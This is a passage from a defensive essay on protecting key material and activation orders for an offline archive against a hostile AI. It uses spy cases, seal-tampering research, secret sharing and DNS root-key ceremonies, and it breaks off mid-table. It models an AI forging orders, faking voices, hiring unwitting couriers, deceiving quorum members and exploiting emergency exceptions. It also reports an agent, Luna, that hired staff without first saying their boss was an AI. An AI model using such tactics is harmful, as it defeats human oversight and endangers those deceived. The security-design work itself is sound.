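John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist whose job gave him access to key lists, the sheets that told operators how to set their cipher machines. *Ultra and the Walker Case*, by the naval officer Esmond Smith (1997), reports that Walker sold such material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. Jerry Whitworth, a friend he had recruited, kept the supply going until 1984. A Soviet defector said the material let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

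Walker's first delivery included a list of the following month's settings for one machine. USNI News (2014) reports that the KGB compared the list's markings and format with papers from another spy and concluded that it was genuine.

In January 1968, North Korea captured a US spy ship carrying the most widely used American cipher machine. The armed services had always assumed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, that a captured machine was useless without the key lists. They did not know that Walker was selling the lists. Custodians who lose one of two safeguards should therefore replace it promptly instead of relying on the other.

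The Navy's physical precautions mostly dealt with carelessness. Boak (1973), in a lecture for the National Security Agency, describes a machine that cut its key card in half when an operator removed it, so nobody could use the card twice. Operators of another machine changed the card every day and destroyed old ones periodically, according to *KWR-37 (JASON)*, a page on a hobbyist's history site. Neither precaution would stop an operator from copying a card before using it.

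*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, an army major. Heath concluded that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not, even in theory, have detected copying. An auditor who counts key lists will find them all present if a thief has only copied them. In a comment under an earlier post by Schneier (2005), a former Navy communicator recalls that two-person control of key material began only after Walker's arrest.

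Soviet ships kept appearing in the right place to watch American exercises, but investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable movements. From the early 1970s, one senior intelligence analyst privately wondered about the codes. Smith suggests the NSA may have been reluctant to doubt systems it had set up, and that the huge cost of replacing them encouraged people to believe they were secure. At an archive, the people who investigate a suspected leak should not be the ones who printed the keys.

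Copying should be easier to notice at an archive than in a Navy radio room. An archive's keys should lie untouched for years, so any sign of handling is suspicious, whereas radio operators handled keys every day and nobody would have thought it odd to see Walker with one. But a copied archive key works until someone replaces it, while a stolen Navy key list was useful for only a limited period.

### Making one copy useless

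The authority can split a key into two parts so that neither part alone reveals anything about the key. Suppose one of the secret numbers used to compute a tag is 4821, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 10007, as before. The authority rolls dice to choose another number, say 6310, and seals it in one package. It seals 8518 in a second package, because 6310 + 8518 = 14828, which leaves a remainder of 4821 when divided by 10007.

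A courier who opens the first package learns only 6310. The secret could still be any number from 0 to 10006, depending on what is in the other package. The same is true of a courier who sees only 8518.

The two packages should travel with different couriers and then stay in separate safes, with different custodians holding the keys. The custodians add the numbers together only when an order arrives. A single insider like Walker could then copy everything within reach but still not forge an order. The weak point is the authority's office, where both numbers start out together. The archive also needs a spare set, because it could lose either of two packages instead of just one.

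### How well seals work

A tamper-evident seal is supposed to show afterwards that someone has opened the package, but it does not keep anyone out. Defeating one means opening the package and closing it again without anyone noticing.

*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gives results for 244 kinds of seal, 19 per cent of which played some part in nuclear safeguards. One person using simple tools could defeat them in an average of 1.4 minutes, with a median of 43 seconds. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Expensive and high-tech seals did hardly any better. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) also reported that every seal tested failed quickly.

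These times do not include getting into a guarded room, and the attackers were specialists who had studied the seals beforehand. But a hostile AI could presumably give an accomplice similar preparation.

Inspectors may not notice much tampering either. At a 2006 conference, 71 experts in tamper detection examined product packaging, some of which a college student had tampered with using simple methods. They did no better than chance.

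Johnston and Warner say that most of the attacks have cheap countermeasures, but that inspectors need to know the weaknesses of the particular seal and to have practised on tampered examples. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argues that a seal's value depends on how people buy, store, record and inspect it, and on what they do when it looks wrong. So custodians should lock up spare seals as carefully as the keys, and keep the list of serial numbers somewhere else.

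An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide that evidence. Johnston prefers "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret sign that they have not been opened. Opening the container destroys the sign, and an intruder who does not know what it was cannot restore it. An inspector who has to report the sign also cannot pretend to have checked. Johnston's team built prototypes from a few dollars' worth of parts, but Johnston and Warner acknowledge problems with battery life and false alarms, both of which would be serious in a rarely visited vault.

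The hotline's key tapes had a simpler safeguard, a stamp across the side of each paper roll. Anyone who unwound a roll could not rewind it at exactly the same tension, so the stamp would look distorted. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) says this provided a high level of security. Given Johnston's results, it seems wiser to treat an undisturbed stamp as mildly reassuring and a distorted one as a reason to replace the tape.

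### Inspecting and replacing the keys

Inspectors should come from outside the archive, in pairs and on dates the custodians cannot predict. They would count the packages, compare each seal with a printed photograph taken on the day of sealing, and sign for what they had personally seen. People who hold shares of one of the internet's master keys send in photographs to prove they still have them. But such a photograph shows only that a package exists, and an AI could fake it.

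Even a good inspector may not notice that a set of keys has been copied, so the authority should also replace the keys on a schedule. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone copies a set unnoticed on 1 per cent of deliveries, with a further 1 per cent chance of this in each year of storage. The table shows the probability that the set in the safe on a random day has been copied.

| Replacement | Chance that the current keys have been copied | Deliveries in 30 years |
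|---|---|---|
| Every month | Just over 1% | 360 |
| Every year | 1.5% | 30 |
| Every 10 years | About 6% | 3 |
| Never | About 14% | 1 |

Replacing the keys yearly gets most of the benefit. Replacing them monthly takes twelve times as many journeys and hardly lowers the risk, because most of the remaining risk comes from the deliveries themselves. The figures also hold only if thefts are isolated. An insider like Walker would copy each new set, so the archive has to change its people as well as its keys. The US military's courier service normally moves its couriers on after three years.

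The authority should not switch to a new set of keys until the couriers return with a signed receipt for it. Otherwise it might send an order using keys that never arrived. After the switch, two people at each end destroy the old set together.

### When a package is missing or doubtful

If a package is missing or its seal is doubtful, custodians should act as if the AI has a copy and stop accepting orders that depend on that package. In peacetime they would send someone for a replacement. During a disaster they might discover a broken seal only when an order arrived, and have no safe way to tell the authority which keys they still trusted.

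One solution is to keep two complete sets in different buildings and have the authority put a tag from each on every order. Custodians who had rejected set A could check the order with set B without sending a message first. They might accept one sound set for opening the archive, but they should insist on two for reconnection. This is a suggestion, not an established procedure.

Two sets would also make sabotage harder. An intruder who could not copy anything might still damage the seals, hoping the custodians would throw away good keys. The AI could try the same thing by sending a false warning that set A was compromised and should be burned. An instruction to destroy or replace keys therefore needs as much authentication as an activation order.

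### Carrying the order

Smith suggested that the Navy consider having officers carry its most sensitive messages by hand. This might be the only way to get an order through during an AI takeover, though couriers would be much slower than radio.

Suppose the authority wants to send order 3156 to an archive by two roads that share no bridge or tunnel, one 180 km long and the other 240 km. The US military's courier rules equate 90 miles (145 km) with an hour and a half's drive, and at that speed the journeys would take about two hours and two and a half. With no traffic lights, little fuel and abandoned cars in the way, 20 km/h is a safer assumption, about the speed of a cyclist. The journeys would then take 9 and 12 hours.

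The order needs two tags, 1819 and 2608, each computed with a different key. (Real tags would also cover the date.) Each courier carries the order with only one of the tags. Two couriers leave at 06:00, and two more leave at noon with the same papers but on the opposite roads.

| Paper | Road | Leaves | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3156 1819 | Short | 06:00 | 15:00 |
| 3156 2608 | Long | 06:00 | 18:00 |
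| 3156 2608 | Short | 12:00 | 21:00 |
| 3156 1819 | Long | 12:00 | 24:00 |

The custodians have both tags by 18:00 if all goes well, by 21:00 if the long road is blocked, and by midnight if the short road is blocked.

Without the noon couriers, losing one paper would cause a much longer delay. The custodians might wait until midnight and then send a messenger back by the short road, arriving at 09:00. If the authority sent a new copy at 10:00, it would reach the archive at 19:00, 19 hours later than the slowest arrival in the table. If each courier independently has a 10 per cent chance of not arriving, the chance of failure would also rise, from about 2 per cent with all four couriers to 19 per cent.

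Separating the tags prevents someone who captures one courier from getting a complete order to hold back and deliver later, though it does not make the order harder to forge. The noon couriers weaken this protection, because an all-day ambush on one road would collect both tags. A three-day expiry date limits the harm. For a reconnection order, the authority might prefer to keep each tag to its own road and accept a longer delay. It could also have a different office produce each tag and employ its own couriers, much as the US Navy keeps its two submarine codes apart.

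### People who work for an AI

An AI might be able to send a person to a custodian's door, since AI agents were already hiring people in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an experiment in which the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco to run. Luna hired two people without telling them at the outset that their only boss would be an AI, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It also found painters online, instructed them by telephone and paid them, as bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports. In August it dismissed a worker for repeated lateness, though Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, notes that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Luna had human backing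 throughout, since Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employed the staff.

AI agents can also hire people for errands, such as collecting a package, through RentAHuman, a marketplace that advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to bring more beer.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on the site. Software had posted 99 of them through channels built for programs, and the median pay across all the jobs was $25. One of the 99 was to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. They cannot rule out that a human was directing the software, and most of the openings were still unfilled. But the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including nearly all the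 programs, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them.

An agent can also direct people without hiring them. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) mentions one user's claim that Meta's Muse agent gave his address to strangers on an online marketplace and sent them to his home.

None of these people was carrying forged orders to a vault. But an AI could hire an honest courier who believed the job came from a ministry. The courier would be calm and friendly and would pass a lie detector test, so custodians learn very little from how a courier behaves.

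### Checking a courier nobody knows

Custodians hardly need to know who is carrying an activation order, because the tags show whether it is genuine. They can take the paper through a hatch, leave the courier outside, and ignore anything the courier adds. The order would be just as valid if a stranger found it beside a crashed car and brought it in.

Delivering new keys is different because no tag protects a key that the custodians have never seen. If the custodians cannot collect the new keys themselves, they could require a letter from the authority, with a tag made from the old keys, telling them to accept a numbered package from a named courier. They would then check the courier's face and signature against a printed file already in the safe, which an AI could not easily change, although it could forge an identity card. Since couriers move on every few years, each could introduce a successor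 in person on a final visit. This introduction matters because an AI could also forge the letter if someone had copied the old keys.

Couriers also need to check the custodians, because an accomplice in a uniform might meet a courier a mile from the archive and offer to take the package. The military's rule about named recipients and specimen signatures guards against this.

A deceived courier is most likely to go to the wrong place or turn back. The AI could phone the courier in their commander's voice and say that the order had been cancelled. The US military requires courier vehicles to have a two-way radio or a mobile phone, and a hidden or remotely operated device that disables the vehicle if someone steals it. An archive's couriers should travel without a phone or anything that works remotely, because the AI could use the phone to find them and might be able to use a remotely operated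 device to stop the car. They should carry a paper map and accept no new instructions on the way.

A bribed courier could copy or destroy a package. A copy of half of a split key would be useless unless the AI also bribed the other courier. A courier carrying an order and one tag could not change the order without being caught, and if another courier was bringing the same order, destroying the paper would only cause a delay. An impostor who took a courier's place could do no more than a bribed courier, provided the custodians kept the door shut.

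## How many people should have to agree, and must they meet?

If the issuing authority has seven members, it could reasonably require three of them to agree to open an archive and five to reconnect it. Members can order an opening without meeting, but they should meet before ordering a reconnection, because an AI that can deceive one of them from a distance can probably use the same story on the others. These thresholds come from a calculation with invented figures, but the organization that guards the internet's most important signing key uses the same two, and its experience shows what can go wrong.

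### Splitting a key among seven people

A key divided between two packages is lost if either package is lost. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method called secret sharing. It splits a secret into any number of shares and lets the user choose how many are needed to rebuild it. Fewer shares than that reveal nothing about the secret.

The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola. Suppose the secret is 4821, and any three of seven members should be able to rebuild it. The authority rolls dice to get two more numbers, say 2306 and 715, and computes a share for each member x:

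share = 4821 + 2306x + 715x² (mod 10007)

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 7842 | 2286 | 8167 | 5471 | 4205 | 4369 | 5963 |

The secret is the value of the formula when x is 0. Members 1, 2 and 3 can find it by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 23,526 − 6858 + 8167 = 24,835, which leaves a remainder of 4821 when divided by 10,007. The multipliers depend on the trio, but there are only 35 trios, so the authority can print all the multipliers on one sheet. To require five members instead of three, the authority adds terms in x³ and x⁴ to the formula.

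If only members 1 and 2 conspire, they know that the secret is 6661 plus the third member's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 10006, and each value gives a different secret. Because the authority chose 2306 and 715 at random, all of these secrets are equally likely. A faster computer does not help them, for the same reason that it does not help someone forge a one-time tag.

A dishonest member can still spoil the result. If member 3 hands in 8267 instead of 8167, the others get 4921, and the custodians reject any order tagged with it. Member 3 knows that 4921 is exactly 100 too high, and so is the only person with the real secret, 4821.

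A fourth share can reveal the lie, because it should equal the first share, minus three times the second, plus three times the third. With member 3's false share, this formula gives 5771, but member 4 has 5471. The group now knows that somebody lied or misread a digit, but not who. A fifth share identifies the false one, because the four honest shares are the only group of four that fits one curve. Members should therefore bring two more shares than the minimum if they can, which means all seven shares when the threshold is five.

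### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Operators sign their records so that computers can detect forged answers, and the operator at each level vouches for the level below. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, looks after the key at the top, called the root key signing key, through its IANA staff. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, this key signs only other keys, so IANA needs it just once every three months.

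IANA keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, inside tamper-resistant devices that can sign with it without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to these devices among several people:

- The ceremony administrator runs the event and holds a guard key to every safe deposit box. It opens a box only together with that box's own key.
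- An internal witness checks each action against a printed script.
- Two safe security controllers each know the combination of one safe. The first safe holds the signing devices and the second holds the deposit boxes. Nobody may serve as controller for both.
- Crypto officers are outside volunteers who each bring the key to one deposit box. The box contains the smart card that authorizes use of the signing device.
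- A system administrator deals with faulty equipment.

Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room, or in the locked cage inside it that holds the safes. Each site has seven crypto officers, none of whom may work for ICANN or for Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the names of the current officers for Culpeper, who come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Publishing the names helps IANA win public trust, but an archive should keep its list on paper in a safe, because an AI could use a published list to decide whom to deceive or threaten.

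A signing ceremony has six main steps:

1. The controllers open the safes. The administrator and the officers unlock the deposit boxes and take out the cards in their sealed bags.
2. The administrator starts a laptop from removable read-only media and connects it to a signing device.
3. Three officers' cards go into the device, one at a time, to activate it.
4. The laptop reads Verisign's list of keys to be signed and displays its fingerprint as a string of words, beginning in one case "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk".
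5. A Verisign employee, whose identity and employment the staff have checked, reads the words aloud from Verisign's own copy. Everyone compares them with the screen.
6. If they match, the device signs enough material for three months. The staff switch it off and seal everything in numbered bags.

IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers' cards, and enough officers must stay in the room while the device is active. The policy also gives every card the same published PIN, 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing and security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching. IANA is moving to newer devices that use USB tokens instead of cards, and a reply in the mailing-list thread *Thales Luna Credentials questions*, apparently from IANA staff, says the tokens will have no PIN.

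According to conference slides by Filip, a Czech crypto officer, one ceremony took 14 people six hours and another took 19 people three and a half hours, though both also included other work. After the most recent ceremony, on 12 November 2026, IANA posted the annotated script, the computer logs and footage from three cameras on the page for *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026).

The cards show that three officers agreed to use the key, and the spoken words show what they agreed to sign. An archive's authority needs both checks. Otherwise, three honest members could approve "open archive 4" while a compromised computer prepared "reconnect archive 4". In the original design, described in *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), Verisign's representative read the words over the telephone. The 2022 procedure still allows this if the participants know the speaker.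 An AI that had replaced the list and controlled the phone line could read the matching words in a voice the participants knew, so an archive should accept the words only from someone in the room.

### Recovery shares that hardly anyone uses

Seven other volunteers hold shares for use in a disaster. If all the signing devices failed, IANA would need five of these shares to decrypt its backups. The crypto officers' cards stay in IANA's safes, but the recovery shareholders keep their cards in places they choose, usually a bank. The backups stay at IANA's two sites, so someone who collected five shares would still have to break in.

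Kim Davies, the head of IANA, described the weaknesses of this arrangement at a conference session transcribed in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). IANA had issued the recovery cards in 2010 and never needed them. The officers use their cards at the quarterly ceremonies, but nobody regularly tested the recovery cards. IANA had planned to bring the shareholders together in 2020 or 2021 to test them, but the pandemic prevented it.

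Each year IANA asked the shareholders to confirm that their cards were safe. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says a shareholder typically sends a photograph of the share with a secret phrase supplied by IANA. The phrase makes it harder to reuse last year's picture, but the photograph cannot show that the card still works.

One shareholder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. He had kept the location of his share secret, as he was supposed to, so neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. They eventually traced it to a safe deposit box at a bank in New York, but settling his affairs and getting access took many months. His family then flew there, had the box drilled open, and found the share still in its sealed bag from 2010.

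Steve Crocker, an internet pioneer, suggested at the same session that shareholders write down where their shares are and split that information among several people. An archive could number each bank and box, then split those numbers with the same arithmetic it uses to split the key. Davies also asked whether the recovery shares were useful at all, since a disaster that destroyed every signing device would probably destroy the backups stored beside them.

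IANA has since dealt with part of the problem. It reissued the recovery credentials at a ceremony in April 2024. IANA's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) had called for all seven shareholders to attend that ceremony in person. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they should now travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update their cards. An archive with much less money could at least have its members rebuild a practice secret from practice shares once a year.

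### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, staff at El Segundo began replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer no longer supported them. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers, says the first replacement went smoothly but the second safe would not open. The ceremony was due the next day. A locksmith expected to drill through the door in a few hours, but it took two days. Three officers were able to stay on and held the ceremony that Saturday evening, three days late.

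Having seven officers did not help with this fault, because they all depended on the same safe. An archive needs a second lock or a second site for anything every member must use, and should keep a drill and the manufacturer's instructions nearby.

The pandemic that followed was a harder test. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options for the April ceremony, to be tried in order:

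- Hold it in Culpeper as planned, with officers from around the world.
- Use only officers who lived in the United States. There were exactly three for Culpeper, so one illness would have stopped the ceremony.
- Hold it in El Segundo with local staff and no officers present.
- Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to switch off their signature checks.

Without a ceremony, those checks would have started to fail in July. ICANN chose the third option. *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the officers sent the items they held to different staff members, and how only seven people were to be in the building while the officers followed online. The ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three, to put off the next meeting. IANA's key manager announced a similar ceremony for February 2021 (Pavez, 2020).

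Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN acknowledged a risk to trust and kept the outside auditor and the live broadcast to reduce it. Given the alternative, its choice seems right. But the choice also showed that the three-of-seven rule depends on staff obeying it, because the cards are in IANA's own building. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if the officers cannot come and there is no time to wait.

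A hostile AI would look for an exception like this. It could ground flights and cut telephone lines until the staff-only procedure applied, and then it would need to deceive only the staff. An archive should therefore have no emergency rule that lowers the number of members required, or should allow one only for opening. Secret sharing helps to enforce this, because too few shares cannot reconstruct the secret, even if someone drills through the locks.

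Another last resort in IANA's procedure is to make and publish a new key. An archive's authority could not do the same during an AI takeover, because custodians would have no way to tell its new key from one the AI had made.

### Three, four or five out of seven

Crocker argued that a quorum's size should be based on estimates of two risks, collusion and absence. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of seven members has a 10 per cent chance of losing a share to the AI, through theft, bribery or deceit, and a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable when the authority needs to send an order. If these events are independent from member to member, the results are as follows.

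| Members required | False activation | Failed activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

With a threshold of three, for instance, the AI succeeds if it gets three or more shares. There are 35 possible trios, so the chance of getting exactly three shares is 35 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁴, or 2.3 per cent. The chance of getting four or more adds about 0.3 percentage points.

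Requiring four people to agree instead of three makes false activation about nine times rarer but failed activation about seven times more common. Three is suitable for opening an archive, and five for reconnecting one, because a mistake there does more lasting harm. Requiring five gives a 15 per cent failure rate, but many of these failures would only be delays. If waiting a week halved each member's chance of being unreachable, the rate would fall to 2.6 per cent.

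Losing a share matters more when the threshold is high. If one member dies and nobody can find that member's share, as nearly happened with Kaminsky's, the authority needs five of the remaining six. The chance of failure then rises from 15 to 34 per cent, so the authority should issue new shares promptly instead of relying on the one spare left.

Crocker mentioned his own rough calculation, in which the levels of protection people might want required groups far larger than seven. With the invented figures used here, the smallest group that keeps false activation below one in a million and failed activation below one in a thousand has 23 members, 12 of whom must agree.

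### When one deception works on everyone

The table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the AI has to defeat each member separately. The AI might instead send all seven the same convincing intelligence report that the threat is over, or find a flaw in the card or envelope that protects every share.

Suppose each member still has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, but half of that risk comes from a single trick that works on everyone or on no one. False activation then happens 5.4 per cent of the time with a threshold of three and 5.0 per cent with a threshold of five. Even the group of 23 could not reduce the rate below 5 per cent, because the shared trick alone succeeds that often. Launch crews who vote on the same forged order have the same problem.

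Absences can also have a common cause. ICANN had chosen officers from many countries to make collusion harder, and in 2020 travel restrictions affected nearly all of them at once. If half of each member's 20 per cent risk of absence comes from an event that keeps everyone away, at least one order in ten fails, however many members must agree.

The choice of members matters as much as their number. Seven officials who work in one ministry and read the same briefings give much less protection than a group that includes people such as an engineer at a waterworks, a judge and a retired signals officer. Members should store their shares in different kinds of places and learn about the emergency from different people. Some could live near the meeting place and others farther away, so a local disaster would not stop all of them.

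### What members gain by meeting

An AI can fill a video call with fake colleagues, as fraudsters did at Arup, but to deceive members who meet in person it would have to send a human impostor. The impostor might carry a real passport, since an AI that controlled government networks could order one in a member's name with the impostor's photograph. So members should admit only people whom at least two others recognize from earlier meetings, rather than rely on papers. This works only if they meet regularly, perhaps at the yearly rehearsal. A retiring member should attend a meeting with their successor, much as retiring root-key officers attend a final ceremony to hand over their credentials.

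Members can also question each other in private. Before any general discussion, two of them could take each arrival aside, without phones, and ask about something from the last meeting that nobody wrote down. The AI cannot easily relay this question to the real member, though the pair should check for hidden earpieces. A member who has received threats can also say so without being overheard.

It is more useful to ask how each member came to believe that the archive should be reconnected than to count how many agree. If all five rely on the same report, they have only one piece of evidence, which the AI may have forged. The case is stronger if one of them has visited the power station and another has spoken face to face with the crew that shut down a data centre. Asking members separately matters because it is hard to tell who knew what once they have talked.

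Finally, a meeting gives people time to object, whereas an official who approves a message alone has no colleague to raise a doubt. A root-key officer who becomes suspicious can walk out, and if only three came, the other two have to stop.

### What meeting costs

The root-key volunteers agree to keep their travel documents valid, and they may have to reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after IANA announces it. That depends on flights, which might not be running after an AI takeover, so an archive's members should live close enough to arrive by bicycle. At the 20 km/h assumed for couriers, someone 160 km away would need to ride for eight hours. The AI could also forge a summons to draw the members out, so the summons needs its own tag. In case the AI blocks a real summons, members could agree in advance to go to a fixed place at noon on the third day after all networks fail.

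An ambush is the most serious danger, because an armed accomplice could seize the whole key if five members carry their shares to one building. IANA advises the couriers who move its key material not to travel as a group, and members should follow the same advice. They could also copy the crypto officers and leave the shares in locked boxes at the meeting place, bringing only the metal keys. A robber on the road would then get a metal key but no share. The boxes would have to be in two or more buildings with different guards, or a burglar could take everything at once.

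These drawbacks are hard to justify for an opening order. Instead of sharing one key, each member could have a separate key and send the custodians an order with their own tag by courier. The custodians would act once they had valid tags from three members for the same order. Nobody would have to rebuild a key, and if a tag was wrong, the custodians would know whose it was supposed to be. However, the members might never discuss the order, so one deception could more easily work on three of them. This arrangement and the rules for reconnection are suggestions, not established procedures.

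### Letting a minority delay an order

With a threshold of five, any three of the seven members can block a reconnection by refusing to take part. If only five members reach the meeting, one refusal is enough. Letting any single member forbid reconnection outright would allow one member whom the AI controls or has deceived to keep the archive offline for good. The case for such a veto is that a wrongful reconnection could do permanent damage, but by the invented figures there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one member is compromised in this way.

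A better rule would let a minority delay an order but not block it. Any two members at the meeting could postpone a reconnection once, for three days. The members would then vote again, and five votes would be enough even if the two still objected. The AI has a 15 per cent chance of controlling two or more members, but using two of them to postpone a reconnection would delay it by only three days.

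The objectors could use the three days to send someone to inspect the place where the clean machines would be connected, or to fetch members who missed the first meeting. An AI that had deceived the majority would have to keep up the deception while people went to look for themselves. If five members had come and one had refused, the delay would also give the other two time to arrive. The same two members should not be able to object again to a reworded version of the order, because repeated delays could amount to a veto.

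Members should raise objections before anyone takes out a share, because the AI could block an objection sent after the order. They should compute the tag only after the second vote, using that day's date. Otherwise, an order that expires after three days would be useless by the time a three-day delay ended.

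## Would custodians follow the procedure under pressure?

Some custodians probably would not. During the Second World War, British officers kept trusting radio messages that lacked the agreed security checks, and about fifty agents died. In 1971, most American broadcasters disregarded an emergency order that carried the correct secret codeword. Custodians could make either mistake even with a sound code, and an AI could push them towards whichever mistake was useful to it. The best protection is to leave custodians as little as possible to decide when an order arrives.

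### The missing security checks

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was a British organization that sent agents into occupied Europe to help resistance groups. Its radio operators put deliberate errors, called security checks, into their messages. A captured operator could leave them out, and London was supposed to realise that the Germans were in control.

Dutch agents Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, and Huub Lauwers, his radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941. The Germans caught Lauwers on 6 March 1942 and forced him to transmit. He left out his security checks and trusted London to notice. The Independent recounts that London told him to receive another agent, who landed on 27 March and was promptly captured. Lauwers also tried to spell "caught" by starting messages with CAU and ending them with GHT, with no effect.

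The Germans used other captured radios in the same way. London told one operator he should be using his security checks, which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. The deception lasted until 1 April 1944, when the Germans ended it with a mocking message to SOE. They had captured 54 agents sent from England, four of whom survived.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, whereas frightened agents in other countries made many. He sent one operator a message so garbled that an ordinary agent could not have read it, and got an answer. His superior told him not to discuss the matter. Marks reported his suspicions in writing in January 1943, but SOE took months to act.

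In autumn 1943, two captured agents escaped and eventually reached London with the truth. The Germans had already sent a message in another agent's name saying the pair had changed sides, so the British imprisoned them. An AI could discredit an archive's couriers in much the same way.

Historians disagree about why London was so slow. M.R.D. Foot, SOE's official historian, attributes it to competent German police work and to incompetence among the British and Dutch in London. Some people in the Netherlands have suspected a traitor, or a British plan to sacrifice the agents to hide where the Allies would invade. Hugh van der Mandele, a Dutch economist, notes that psychologists would probably call it tunnel vision instead of stupidity. Citing Foot, he adds that other SOE sections missed signs that the Germans were operating their radios just as badly. That counts against the theory of a traitor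 in the Dutch section, because the same thing happened elsewhere without one.

SOE also had a motive to believe the messages. Van der Mandele says that until March 1943, SOE had only two other operations it could present as great successes. Missing checks also had an innocent explanation. The newsletter heroespath points out that operators made mistakes and radio links garbled messages.

That explanation was reasonable for one message but not for a long series. Suppose, using invented figures, that London thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an operator is in German hands. Checks are missing from one in five of a free operator's messages and from all of a captured operator's. The chance of capture rises to 36 per cent after one message without checks, 74 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. It would rise more slowly if some operators were habitually careless, but London seems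 to have excused each message separately without considering them together.

Custodians who check tags do not need to guess whether a failure was innocent. If a smudged digit makes a genuine order fail, they can reject that copy and wait for the authority to send another.

### A genuine codeword sent by mistake

In 1971 the US president could take over radio and television in a war through the Emergency Broadcast System. A warning centre in Colorado could send an order to stations over the teletype lines that normally carried news from the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI). Every three months, each station received a sealed envelope with the codewords for each day.

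On Saturday 20 February, a civilian clerk at the centre was due to send the weekly test from a punched paper tape, but he put the tape for a real emergency into the machine instead. According to Broadcasting (1971), a trade magazine, he had worked there for 15 years and could not imagine how he had done it.

Flawn Williams has described what happened at Channel 44, the small Chicago television station where he was working. He opened the envelope with shaking hands and found the day's two words, "hatefulness" to authenticate an alert and "impish" to authenticate its end. The alert contained the right word and an instruction to broadcast a text called Message One, but the emergency folder held only Message Two, which warned of something worse. None of the three people on duty had been taught what to do. They played part of the usual sign-off and went off the air without telling viewers why.

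WGN, Chicago's main emergency station, followed the procedure exactly. Its staff checked the codeword at 8:38, checked it again with the engineer at the transmitter at 8:40, and began broadcasting the emergency announcement at 8:44. The second check was no help because the codeword was genuine.

Most stations carried on as normal. Broadcasting found that many doubted the alert because it came exactly when they expected a test. Staff at WNBC in New York noticed that an alarm bell meant to accompany a real alert had not rung, and WABC noticed that its network was not sending emergency reports. Another New York station said it might have obeyed during something like the Cuban missile crisis. Stations in Washington had received nothing over their direct line to the White House. Many others saw the alert only after someone had cancelled it.

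Williams says that fewer than half the country's stations checked whether the message was authentic and fewer than a tenth went off the air. The second figure slightly overstates how many stations disobeyed, since about 2,800 had permission to stay on the air in an emergency.

The doubters were right, but their reasoning would be dangerous at an archive. As Williams realised, an enemy might attack at the hour of the test because everyone would assume a mistake. An AI that wanted a genuine order to fail could keep the other channels quiet, so custodians would find no confirmation. If it wanted them to obey a forged order, it could fill those channels with reports of a crisis.

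### Why the cancellation was slow to be believed

The warning centre's attempts to cancel the alert caused almost as much confusion as the alert itself. The table lists the main messages Williams saw, with times given in Chicago time.

| Time | Message | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 8:33 | Emergency alert | "Hatefulness" (correct) |
| 8:50 | AP says the centre used the wrong tape | None |
| Just after 8:50 | The centre cancels the alert | None |
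| 8:59 | The centre cancels it again | "Hatefulness" (wrong word) |
| 9:13 | The centre cancels it again | "Impish" (correct) |

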